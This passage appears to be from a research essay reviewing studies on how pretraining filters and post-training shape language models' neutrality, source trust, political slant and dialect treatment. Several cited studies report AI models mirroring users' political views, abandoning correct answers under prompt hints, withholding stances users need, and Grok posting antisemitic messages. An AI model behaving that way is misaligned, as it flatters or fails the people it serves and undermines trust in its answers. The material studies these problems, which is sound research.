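### An experiment that would test the claim directly

None of these experiments compares matched models trained with and without a publisher-based filter and then measures balance, reticence or deference to officials. Researchers could build one largely from methods they have already used. They would need one large crawl from before the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to keep out chatbot answers whose neutral tone came from post-training. After basic cleaning, they would remove the newspapers and Wikipedia pages that served as the reference set, so that models could learn from these only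 through the filter's choice of other pages. They would then make four training collections of equal size:

1. A random sample of the cleaned pages.
2. The pages that score highest on a classifier trained on newspapers and Wikipedia.
3. Random pages with the same mix of topics and formats as the second collection.
4. The pages that score highest on an equally strict classifier trained on explanations and instructions.

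The third collection uses the method that Wettig and colleagues applied to FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and would show whether any effect comes only from having more news reports and fewer product pages. The fourth would show whether any strict filter has the same effect. Apple's experiments suggest that the good and ordinary examples should match in length, because otherwise the classifier may learn to sort pages by length.

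The models would have to be fairly large. Those in the register study averaged just under 30% on a four-option test of broad knowledge, where guessing gives 25%, so they are probably too weak to test how a model handles two conflicting sources. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* are a better guide to the size needed. Each took about 20,000 hours on an H100 AI chip. Training three models on each collection, to see how much results vary by chance, would take about 240,000 hours. A version that uses less compute could change only the last 10% of base training, a stage at which the added documents about well-behaved AI produced most of their benefit.

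Each model would then go through two kinds of post-training. One would teach it to follow instructions using only tasks such as translation, arithmetic and summarising. The other would also reward even-handed answers to contested questions. The researchers would test the models before and after each kind, using several measures:

- **Default voice:** how often passages written without a prompt use "I" or attribute statements to a source.
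- **Reticence:** how often the model declines to give its own view on contested questions. Settled questions, such as whether slavery was wrong, would show whether it is following a norm or avoiding every moral judgement.
- **Balance:** whether the model sets out the main opposing arguments when a user asks only for a verdict, and whether it stops doing so when the evidence is one-sided.
- **Deference:** which of two conflicting figures the model accepts when one comes from an official and the other from a resident. Researchers would swap the labels and keep the figures the same, then add evidence that the official had been wrong before.

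A base model may not answer questions, so researchers could instead compare the probabilities it assigns to two prepared continuations, one stating an opinion and the other attributing it to somebody.

A few hundred questions might not be enough to detect a small difference between two models. Suppose one model declines to answer 30% of the time and the other 35%. With 300 separate questions for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 3.8 percentage points, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points, and the same gap would be fairly convincing evidence of a real difference.

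The competing accounts predict different results:

| Account | Before post-training | After identical post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Filters pass on editorial norms | The publisher filter produces more reticence, balance and deference than any other collection | The difference shrinks but remains |
| Filters matter through the mix of topics and formats | The publisher filter and the random pages with its mix produce similar models, which differ from the other two | Any remaining difference follows the mix |
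| Filters mainly remove noise | Both filters improve ability, with no difference in dispositions between them | The models differ only in ability |
| Post-training teaches the neutral voice | The collections make little difference to dispositions | All models become even-handed if post-training rewards it, and not otherwise |

The last two accounts could both be right. The publisher filter might also change the model's default voice without affecting its reticence or deference, in which case it would have passed on a style rather than a norm.

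If the tests found no effect from the filters, they might not be sensitive enough to detect one. The researchers could check this by training another model on the random sample plus a small set of documents in which writers explain why they keep their opinions out of their reports. If that model became more reticent and the publisher-filtered one did not, this would show that the tests work and that the filter had little or no effect.

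## Tests of the sources, sides and dialects that released models favour

Without an experiment of that kind, researchers have to work with finished models, whose training they can't vary. Their tests can show that a model has a tendency, but seldom where it came from. The best-documented tendency is to favour some news outlets over others.

### Identical stories under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six companies, including two small versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. The researchers wrote pairs of news stories with the same content, put a different outlet's name on each and asked the model which story had higher journalistic standards. They varied the order of the stories so that position could not determine the result. An outlet's score was the share of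 comparisons it won, which would be about 50% for every outlet if the model judged only the text.

The larger models' results were far from 50%, while the smallest Llama and Qwen models showed little preference between outlets. Models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets in a similar order, usually with left-leaning and centrist ones above right-leaning ones. Khan and colleagues suggest this agreement may come from the large amount of web text the models share.

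Post-training can change these preferences a great deal. Two of the models were built on the same base, Llama 3.1 8B, so any filter applied in pretraining had affected both equally. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on worked reasoning from its R1 model. Their preferences differed markedly. The preferences may still have begun in pretraining, since both models could have inherited a ranking that later training altered in one of them.

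An outlet's score shows how often a model chose it but not how much the name mattered, because a very slight preference can decide every comparison between stories with the same content. Khan and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test with AllSides, a site that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles about the same event side by side. For each of 3,855 events, the model picked one of three articles, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped between articles.

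Most models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the names. When the researchers put those outlets' names on right-leaning articles, the models' choices largely followed the names. An instruction not to favour any source did little, and sometimes strengthened the preference. Instructions to give a factor more weight worked better. In a shopping task, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to care about price. Hiding the source's name is therefore a more reliable way to get a judgement of the text alone than telling the model to ignore it.

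Khan and colleagues also looked for a cause in pretraining text but did not determine one. They counted how often outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten widely used collections. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. Such a count includes both praise and complaint, so the models may still have learned from what people wrote about each outlet. A quality filter could indirectly affect what they learned by changing which of those descriptions remain in the training text.

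### Governments, newspapers and private individuals

Well-known outlets have political reputations, which makes it hard to test whether models favour institutions in general. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and each named a source: a government agency, a newspaper, a social media user or a private person. The model had to choose between the two values. The study presented each of the 7,440 conflicts in both orders.

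The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

In the swimming pool example, suppose a model gives repair costs of $1.2 million and $800,000 a 50% probability each. If the probability of $1.2 million rises to 65% when its table names the council and the other table names a resident, the model's preference for the council is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the original probability removes any tendency to favour one figure for other reasons.

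Governments ranked first overall and newspapers second, ahead of private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, whether a table had a source mattered much more than whether that source was a government or a social media user. Naming a government source for a table raised the probability of that table's answer by 29.6 points when the other table had no source, but by only 3.4 points when the other table came from a social media user.

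When the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Naming two users above a single table shifted the result by only about 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their preference for the government's table.

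Schuster and colleagues also included the option that the question couldn't be answered, which was the sensible reply when two equally plausible values had no source. OLMo-2 32B gave this option a probability of 0.2%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59%. Eleven models still produced the same ranking of sources. But all these tests used short factual questions in English with the possible answers supplied, so they don't show how a model writing freely would present the council's figure.

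### When trust in a source is reasonable

A preference for established sources can be correct. Suppose that a newspaper gets a certain kind of fact right 90% of the time and an anonymous account 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the newspaper is:

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 86%

A source's name gives readers useful evidence. Schuster and colleagues consider it generally good to trust institutions, but point out that interest groups can capture them and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible about their own lives than official accounts are.

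Some of Khan and colleagues' results suggest that models use a source's track record sensibly. When models chose research papers, they picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health and medicine but 19% of the time for computer vision. Other results look more like a reaction to familiar words. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name and in 53% under its social media handle. Models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the year it was founded or the number of years since.

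The strongest evidence that the models' preferences between sources aren't purely sensible is that repetition can reverse them, since an unreliable account doesn't become more reliable by posting twice. In political coverage, an outlet's good record on facts is a reason to believe its figures, but a weaker reason to show readers only its view of an event. A model that picks one article out of three on AllSides may choose an accurate one every time and still narrow the range of opinion its users see.

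### Whether models treat both sides alike

Tests of balance often use paired requests. A researcher asks a model to argue for a position and then against it, and another model judges whether it helped equally with both. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports results for several recent models, along with how often they refused and how often they volunteered caveats or opposing arguments when the user had asked for one side:

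| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals | Opposing views volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 3% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 7% | 27% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 10% | 30% |

"Balance" needs a definition because the last two columns measure different forms of it. A model that wrote two equally fierce, one-sided essays would get a perfect score for even-handedness, though neither essay would pass as a balanced news report. The paper treats volunteering the other side as a stylistic choice by whoever trains the model. Its training method raised even-handedness from 82% to 98% but the rate of opposing views only from 39% to 43%.

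In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) applied the paired method to 11 models in 16 languages. A judge model rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs as uneven. These pairs were concentrated in gender, immigration and climate change, three of the 14 topics. For every model, most uneven pairs favoured the argument for the position in the prompt, such as support for environmental policies. The models also hedged more when they argued against the position.

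The judge assessed whether a model helped both sides equally, regardless of the evidence for each. That is reasonable for environmental policy, but a model could lose marks for adding a warning to an article that opposed such a policy by denying global warming, a correction that Wikipedia's rule of due weight would require. The overall share of pairs rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judge models, though they agreed on which topics were worst.

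Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where a model's neutral writing fell between its own arguments for and against a position. They had each model write ten passages for each side and ten neutral ones, then trained a small classifier to separate the two sides and used it to score the neutral passages. This method needs no outside definition of the political centre. Differences in wording between prompts for the same model, language and topic accounted for 88% of the variation, so testing a model with only a few prompts reveals little about it. Of the remaining variation, the language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much as the choice of model.

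The models shifted in similar ways from one language to another. This could reflect patterns in each language's web text, but all the models received the same translated phrases, whose wording might have caused part of the shift. The researchers had no access to the models' training data, so they couldn't trace the pattern to it.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views and balances approval between them. The study collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people on 20 issues, and found that answers could win high approval from both sides on every issue. This standard rewards answers that readers feel are fair. It could also penalise an accurate answer that one group dislikes, so it works best where the dispute is mainly about values.

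Scoring a model by the range of views it presents still involves such judgements. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates coverage, the share of people's views that the model mentions, from validity, the share of the model's views that people actually hold or find defensible. If residents hold five views on closing a local pool and a model lists four views, three of which are among those five, coverage is 60% and validity is 75%. Both figures depend on who drew up the list of five.

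Some scoring rules adopt newsroom standards directly. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes neutrality standards, written by senior experts, that "closely mirror editorial norms" in government agencies, political institutions and major news organisations. Under these standards, a model should correct a false premise and give a balanced answer to a question about what ought to happen. It should also write a one-sided piece if the user asks for one, and refusing counts against it. A high score shows that a model's answers meet these norms, but the model may not have learned them from journalism.

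### Hedging, refusal and false balance

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models directly for false balance. Simulated users, ranging from neutral to strongly sceptical, asked about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon thought a sceptical user might push a model to present settled science as one view among several.

A judge model first graded the answers for false balance from 0 to 3, but nearly all scored close to zero. Cheon then counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented the question as a two-sided debate. On climate change, strong scepticism from the user nearly tripled Llama's rate of phrases asserting the consensus and left its rate of false-balance phrases unchanged. Qwen asserted the consensus somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers barely changed. But Llama's rebuttals of vaccine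 myths became slightly weaker when the user was sceptical.

Cheon's combined measure adds hedging to false balance and subtracts assertion, so a cautious answer counts as a retreat. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses the opposite standard for contested subjects, such as seed oils or the causes of historical collapses. A program counts hedging words, and a well-calibrated model is expected to hedge at least 67% of the time. Both standards make sense for the questions chosen, but someone must first decide which questions are settled. Counting words also can't distinguish a justified qualification from a reflexive "some experts believe".

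Whether a model shows balance can depend on the form of the question. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) asked models for yes-or-no answers and found no balanced reasoning under most conditions, and never more than 11%. Abortion and LGBT rights were the notable exceptions, since the models tended to avoid a direct yes or no on both. The paper suggests that developers may have hard-coded this behaviour, but it did not examine how the models were trained.

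The clearest evidence about reticence comes from Timoneda (2026), *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, an experiment with 7,500 conversations and six AI systems. Simulated users revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two judge models scored whether the system took a position and, separately, what the position was. A reply that set out both sides without choosing counted as a refusal. Many audits instead place such replies at the midpoint of the scale, so a system that refuses everyone can have the same average as one that agrees with both liberals and conservatives.

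On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered every kind of user and mirrored their views, while Google's Gemma 4 refused to answer anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position 35% of the time when the user was strongly conservative, and almost never with other users. Grok 4.3 went along with only conservative users. All six systems went along with users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion could have taken a side. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave firm answers to every kind of user.

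Timoneda set the correct scores in advance, at 4 to 6 out of 10 (neutral) for abortion and Catalan independence and 10 for climate change and Nazism. A reporter following the norm of balance would draw a similar line between open and settled questions. But several of these systems treated users differently according to their politics, whereas a newspaper prints the same article for all its readers. Only Gemma's uniform refusal on abortion closely resembles a reporter's practice of withholding opinions.

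The differences between the six systems suggest that each company's own choices matter a great deal, since the systems should have behaved more alike if the web text all developers share had taught them to withhold opinions. Those choices could include filtering, post-training and instructions added to the finished product, and Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a behaviour.

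### How models judge and serve speakers of different dialects

In the best-known test of dialect prejudice, published in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4, tweets in African American Language and versions of the same tweets in standard English. The models associated the writers of the African American Language tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal sentences. The same models were more favourable when a prompt named the writer's race. Training on human feedback, which was meant to remove prejudice, widened this gap and left the prejudice against the dialect in place.

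Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, found that the paired tweets differed in more than dialect. The people who produced the standard English versions were told to correct punctuation, expand abbreviations and remove emoticons. They often removed swearing too, against their instructions, so in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to informality or profanity. The same confusion of dialect with register complicates audits of filters.

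Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, took 260 pairs from the same collection, so their results share this weakness. They added versions in Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English and asked ten open models to judge the writers as tenants, neighbours and roommates. They compared each adjective's probability after a text in one of these varieties with its probability after the standard American version.

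Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American Language and 13% more probable after Nigerian Pidgin, but 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English. The prestige of the variety seems to matter, because prejudice against Nigerians in general would not produce opposite effects for the two Nigerian varieties. The effects were modest, between 1.03 and 1.51 times as large as the changes the researchers found when they compared trivial statements, such as liking red and liking blue. Some pairs of opposites became more probable together, such as "clean" and "dirty" for roommates who wrote in African American Language.

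The models may judge some dialects more negatively partly because those dialects are less familiar to them. Their perplexity averaged 243 on African American Language and 195 on Nigerian Pidgin, compared with 71 on standard American English and 46 on Nigerian Standard English. Higher perplexity went with more negative judgements, though four varieties are too few to show a general relationship. A language model had also written both Nigerian versions, which may have made the standard one unusually easy to predict. A dialect may be unfamiliar to a model for reasons other than filtering.

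Dialect can also change how a model interprets a message. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the African American English and standard English versions of the same tweet received different labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. The preference for standard English was strongest with constructions such as "ain't nobody".

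A model's impression of the writer may affect its answers too. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small models to detect whether a prompt's writer came across as warm or competent. These impressions predicted the quality of the model's answer and how much it hedged. The use of African American Language was one of the features that predicted the impressions. A model's hedging may therefore depend on how the user writes as well as on how contested the subject is, though this is a correlation and the impression need not cause the hedging.

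Harvey and colleagues tested how Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, handles different dialects. They used a rule-based program to rewrite shopping questions in five varieties of English, and varied punctuation and spelling separately to distinguish the effects of dialect from those of informality. When a question about a product included the verb "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases. When the question omitted "is", as speakers of African American Language and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"), Rufus failed in 25 of 36 cases and searched for other products instead. The fault might lie in the language model or in the software that decides when to start a search. Harvey and colleagues think that training Rufus to handle this one grammatical pattern could greatly improve its service to speakers of both varieties.

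## Whether the neutral voice comes from pretraining or from later training

Different parts of what people call a neutral voice appear at different stages of training, judging by comparisons of models before and after post-training. When a model takes a political side, that leaning often seems to be present already in the base model. The habit of not taking a side mostly appears after post-training, as does much of the formal style.

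### Political slant in the training text

In one of the best-known early comparisons, published in 2024, David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most of them scored left of centre. Five base models scored close to the centre, but this is only weak evidence that post-training caused the chatbots' lean, because the base models' answers were often incoherent and random answers also average out near the centre.

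In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training text as well as the models. For their September 2026 revision, they sampled four pretraining collections and two sets of post-training examples for Olmo 3. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Political documents made up about 5.4% of the pretraining text and 2.5% of the post-training text. The pretraining collections held 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and the post-training sets held about 4.5 to 6.3.

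The direction of this lean is more certain than its size. An earlier version of the study used a different labelling model and the data for Olmo 2, and found ratios from 2.3 to about 12. On news articles that people had labelled, each of the two newer models correctly labelled only about half of the left-leaning articles but around 70% of the right-leaning ones, so the counts may understate the lean. The models also labelled roughly one neutral article in ten as partisan. About 95% of web documents are neutral, so even a much lower error rate on them could account for many of the documents labelled as political.

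The researchers checked their result by counting documents from 94 American news sites. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matching documents in three of the collections. But the researchers had classed 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) as left-leaning, so the check adds little support for their result.

They then measured positions on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection, in the documents and in the models' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's stances varied from issue to issue exactly in step with those in its training text. In the table, supervised fine-tuning is training on examples of good answers, and preference training is training on pairs of better and worse answers.

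| Model | Training text | Correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Main pretraining text | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Later, more selective pretraining text | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning examples | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, finished | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
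| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88. The Olmo 3 base model already matches its data closely, and the figure rises only slightly in later training, so Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes the link between the data and the model's stances.

These high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each rests on only eight points, so the intervals are wide. Base models often gave unusable answers, and the Olmo 3 base model had no clear stance on two of the eight issues. Nobody retrained a model on altered text to see whether its stances changed. The pretraining collections' stances also have an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model would probably match another developer's data almost as well as its own. The correlations show that models share the broad lean of web text, but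 they can't show which collection or training stage a model got it from.

RefinedWeb and Olmo 3's training data lean the same way politically, even though only Olmo 3's developers used a quality classifier. RefinedWeb's developers cleaned their text with rules and removed duplicates. This is evidence against filtering as the main source of political slant, because if it were, RefinedWeb should have leaned much less.

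Filtering may still strengthen the lean. On foreign policy and economic policy, the stances in Olmo 3's pretraining text were roughly twice as strong as those in RefinedWeb and The Pile, the two least curated collections. In the earlier version of the study, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rose from 2.3 in RefinedWeb to 3.1 in the most strictly selected text for Olmo 2. In that text, established news outlets were prominent among the sources of left-leaning documents but almost absent among the sources of right-leaning ones. However, the collections also differ in ways other than filtering, and the study included no unfiltered crawl.

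*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) avoided unusable answers by putting worked examples in the prompt. With this method, post-training had a small or moderate effect on the slant of most answers but reversed it on several questions. For example, it reversed the slant of two Llama 3.1 models on a question about stay-at-home parenting. This fits the view that pretraining supplies most of the slant and post-training changes it on some questions.

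A left-leaning model is not neutral, and researchers can infer little from a model's political slant about whether it has learned to withhold opinions.

### Style before and after post-training

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared the styles of base and finished models. They gave each model about 500 words from a human text, such as a news article, a blog post or a podcast transcript, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then used 66 features of grammar and vocabulary to compare the result with what the human writer had written next.

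The base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to human style. The finished versions and OpenAI's GPT-4o used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. They used -ing clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. One simple type of classifier could tell base Llama text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the finished models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

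Both versions of Llama had the same pretraining, so a quality filter can't explain the difference between them. The new style also differs somewhat from a reporter's. GPT-4o used the word "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, a rate few news editors would allow. Reinhart and colleagues describe the style as dense and informational, and the finished models kept it even when the task was to continue informal speech.

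Finished models also make other people's writing less personal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model's help contained 50% fewer pronouns than essays they wrote alone. When the researchers asked models to make only minimal edits to a draft, pronouns still fell by 31% to 56%. The study did not include base models, so it cannot separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Reinhart and colleagues' results make post-training a more likely cause than a filter that gave lower scores to pages with "I".

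Comparisons with recent base models may understate the effect of post-training, because those models may already have picked up some of the assistant's style from chatbot text on the web. For this reason, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) included davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They compared 16 models and found that most shifted human texts towards more informational and explicit prose.

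### When models start to withhold opinions

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences before and after post-training. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". It wrote in the Heritage Foundation's voice when the prompt named that conservative think tank, and as "we" when the prompt named the ACLU, a civil liberties group. The post-trained model gave neutral answers to all 84 prompts. For example, it called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments on each side.

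This result is some evidence against the idea that models learn neutrality from filtered data. Meta selected Llama 3's web text partly with a classifier that identifies pages Wikipedia might cite, yet the base model argued for whichever side the prompt suggested. Filtering did not stop the model from taking sides, though an unfiltered version might have been even more partisan.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, found a smaller change in the same direction. They collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and asked models to choose between supporting a post, opposing it, staying neutral and being unsure. The share of neutral answers was higher after post-training in all three model families:

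| Model | Base version | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |

Llama looks far less neutral here than in Tam's experiment, probably because a list of options encourages it to pick a side, while Tam's prompts let it set out several views.

The best evidence on what causes the change comes from *Value Drifts* (2025), in which Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained the same base models on two sets of examples. One set, WildChat, contains real users' conversations with an older chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. The other, Alpaca, contains machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers supported the position in question. They then tested the models with 550 questions on 11 topics.

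Training on WildChat raised one small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training on Alpaca raised it by one point and instead made supportive answers more common. Developers generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to shape how they answer political questions. A model can therefore pick up a neutral voice from an older chatbot's answers without anyone intending it, and without training on newspapers or encyclopedias at that stage.

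Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training afterwards usually changed the models' stances little, though one method lowered the probability of a neutral answer about climate change by 24 percentage points. They attribute the generally small effect to standard preference datasets, in which the better and worse answers differ more in style than in stance. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one common method shifted the models' stances substantially.

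*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned from preference pairs to take no stance. A judge model classed 96% of its answers to one set of questions as neutral, and 45% of its answers to another. The researchers considered the model highly undesirable because it avoided taking a stance even when a user needed one.

Supervised fine-tuning also has a large effect on nonpolitical habits. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often hints in the prompt made OLMo 2 switch away from answers it otherwise got right. The rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the base versions of two Gemini 3 models, and the resulting models behaved much like the released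 ones on most safety tests. The researchers did not claim that this holds for other companies' models.

These studies show that post-training can create the habit of withholding opinions in a base model that lacks it, and nobody has shown that a quality filter can do the same. But none of the studies varied the pretraining text, so they can't rule out that it contributes too. *Alignment Pretraining* showed that differences in pretraining can survive identical post-training, at least for text about how an AI should behave.

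### What developers and governments ask for

Developers also say openly that they want a neutral voice. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version, including "Assume an objective point of view". Under this rule, the model should by default describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly and give more attention to those with better evidence. This approach is closer to Wikipedia's principle of due weight than to a reporter's habit of quoting two sides.

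According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the rules also forbid steering users by emphasising some perspectives and leaving out others. Businesses building on OpenAI's models may specialise them or change their tone, but may not present them as neutral while secretly using them to push an agenda. Newsrooms also worry about undisclosed interests.

OpenAI departs from journalism by letting users turn objectivity off. Another rule requires its models to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. For example, a resident could ask ChatGPT for a fierce column against closing the town pool and get one. A wire reporter would not rewrite a story to suit a reader, though a newspaper might print the resident's column on its opinion page.

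Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave and why, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. In the January 2026 version, Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on hotly disputed political questions, though it may say that it has a view and politely decline to share it. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't welcome the answer. When Martin Baron defended objectivity, he also appealed to the example of judges and rejected false balance.

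Claude was already unusually reticent before Anthropic published this text. *MillStone* (2025) asked nine models to take a stance on controversial issues, and only Claude Opus 4 frequently refused. This again suggests that reticence depends on each company's own choices.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published political bias tests. OpenAI's, from October 2025, used about 500 prompts to check for five faults. Two of these, stating a political opinion as the model's own and covering only one side, correspond closely to breaches of the objectivity norm and of balance. The other three were dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and refusing to answer without good reason. Anthropic's test, from November 2025, measured Claude's even-handedness with 1,350 paired requests.

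Anthropic has also said that, during reinforcement learning, it rewarded Claude for answers that would not let a reader identify it as liberal or conservative. In Anthropic's case, then, no one needs to infer from experiments that post-training teaches a neutral voice.

The American government has its own definition of neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral, and in December the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these requirements into contracts. Much of the order resembles a newsroom code, including its emphasis on accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. But it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that models should not favour. A reporter following the norm of balance would describe the dispute over such programmes without calling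 either side's position a dogma. The order also allows developers to build in partisan judgements if users ask for them or can readily see them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, departs furthest from journalists' trust in established sources. In instructions it published in July 2025, it told its chatbot Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok was therefore supposed to practise balance while giving newspapers less credit than reporters and Wikipedia editors do. xAI also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, but removed that line the same month, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. A company can add or delete such instructions without retraining the model, so they can change its manner overnight.

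*PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero, and its scores varied far more than most other models'. Grok's result suggests that a developer's choices can offset a slant in the web text that developers share.

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles Grok writes or adapts from Wikipedia. Musk presented it as an answer to bias in Wikipedia. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that it cited sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and did so more often than Wikipedia does. Its articles are written in an encyclopedia's impersonal style, so a word-based filter trained on Wikipedia would probably give them high scores regardless of their slant or sources.

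These rules differ most over whom a model should believe. All ask for accuracy, and most ask for some form of balance. Jay Rosen's objection to "the view from nowhere" could apply to any of them, since each lets its author decide which questions are open.

### How deep the training goes

A model that gives balanced answers may still carry the political associations it learned in pretraining. Using tweets by members of Congress, Tam found a pattern in Llama's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening narrower parts of this pattern, such as one linked to attacks on Joe Biden, made the base model's writing partisan but left the finished model's writing balanced. In earlier work, however, strengthening the whole pattern had made the finished model's writing partisan too. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects partisan knowledge from the model's answers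 without removing it. This conclusion comes from one small model, and Tam identified the pattern in its finished version, so comparisons with the base version are less certain.

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, found something similar in models that give advice. On public policy, two of the six models declined to reach a verdict, three adopted and amplified the user's position, and one overrode it. One model followed users' politics almost perfectly, yet a simple classifier could identify the model's own side from its internal activity with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Models can therefore have a leaning that doesn't show in their answers.

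The effects of post-training may also depend more on how a user words a question than the effects of pretraining do. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked each version of Olmo 3 to make thousands of random choices, such as naming a popular butterfly, and then to make the same choices in everyday situations, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Preferences that persisted in the new setting affected 9.8% of the questions in the base model and 12.6% in the finished one. The share affected by preferences that disappeared rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Choosing a butterfly differs from judging a political issue, but if reticence works in the same way, a model might decline to judge an issue when a user asks directly and take a side when the same issue comes up in another task.

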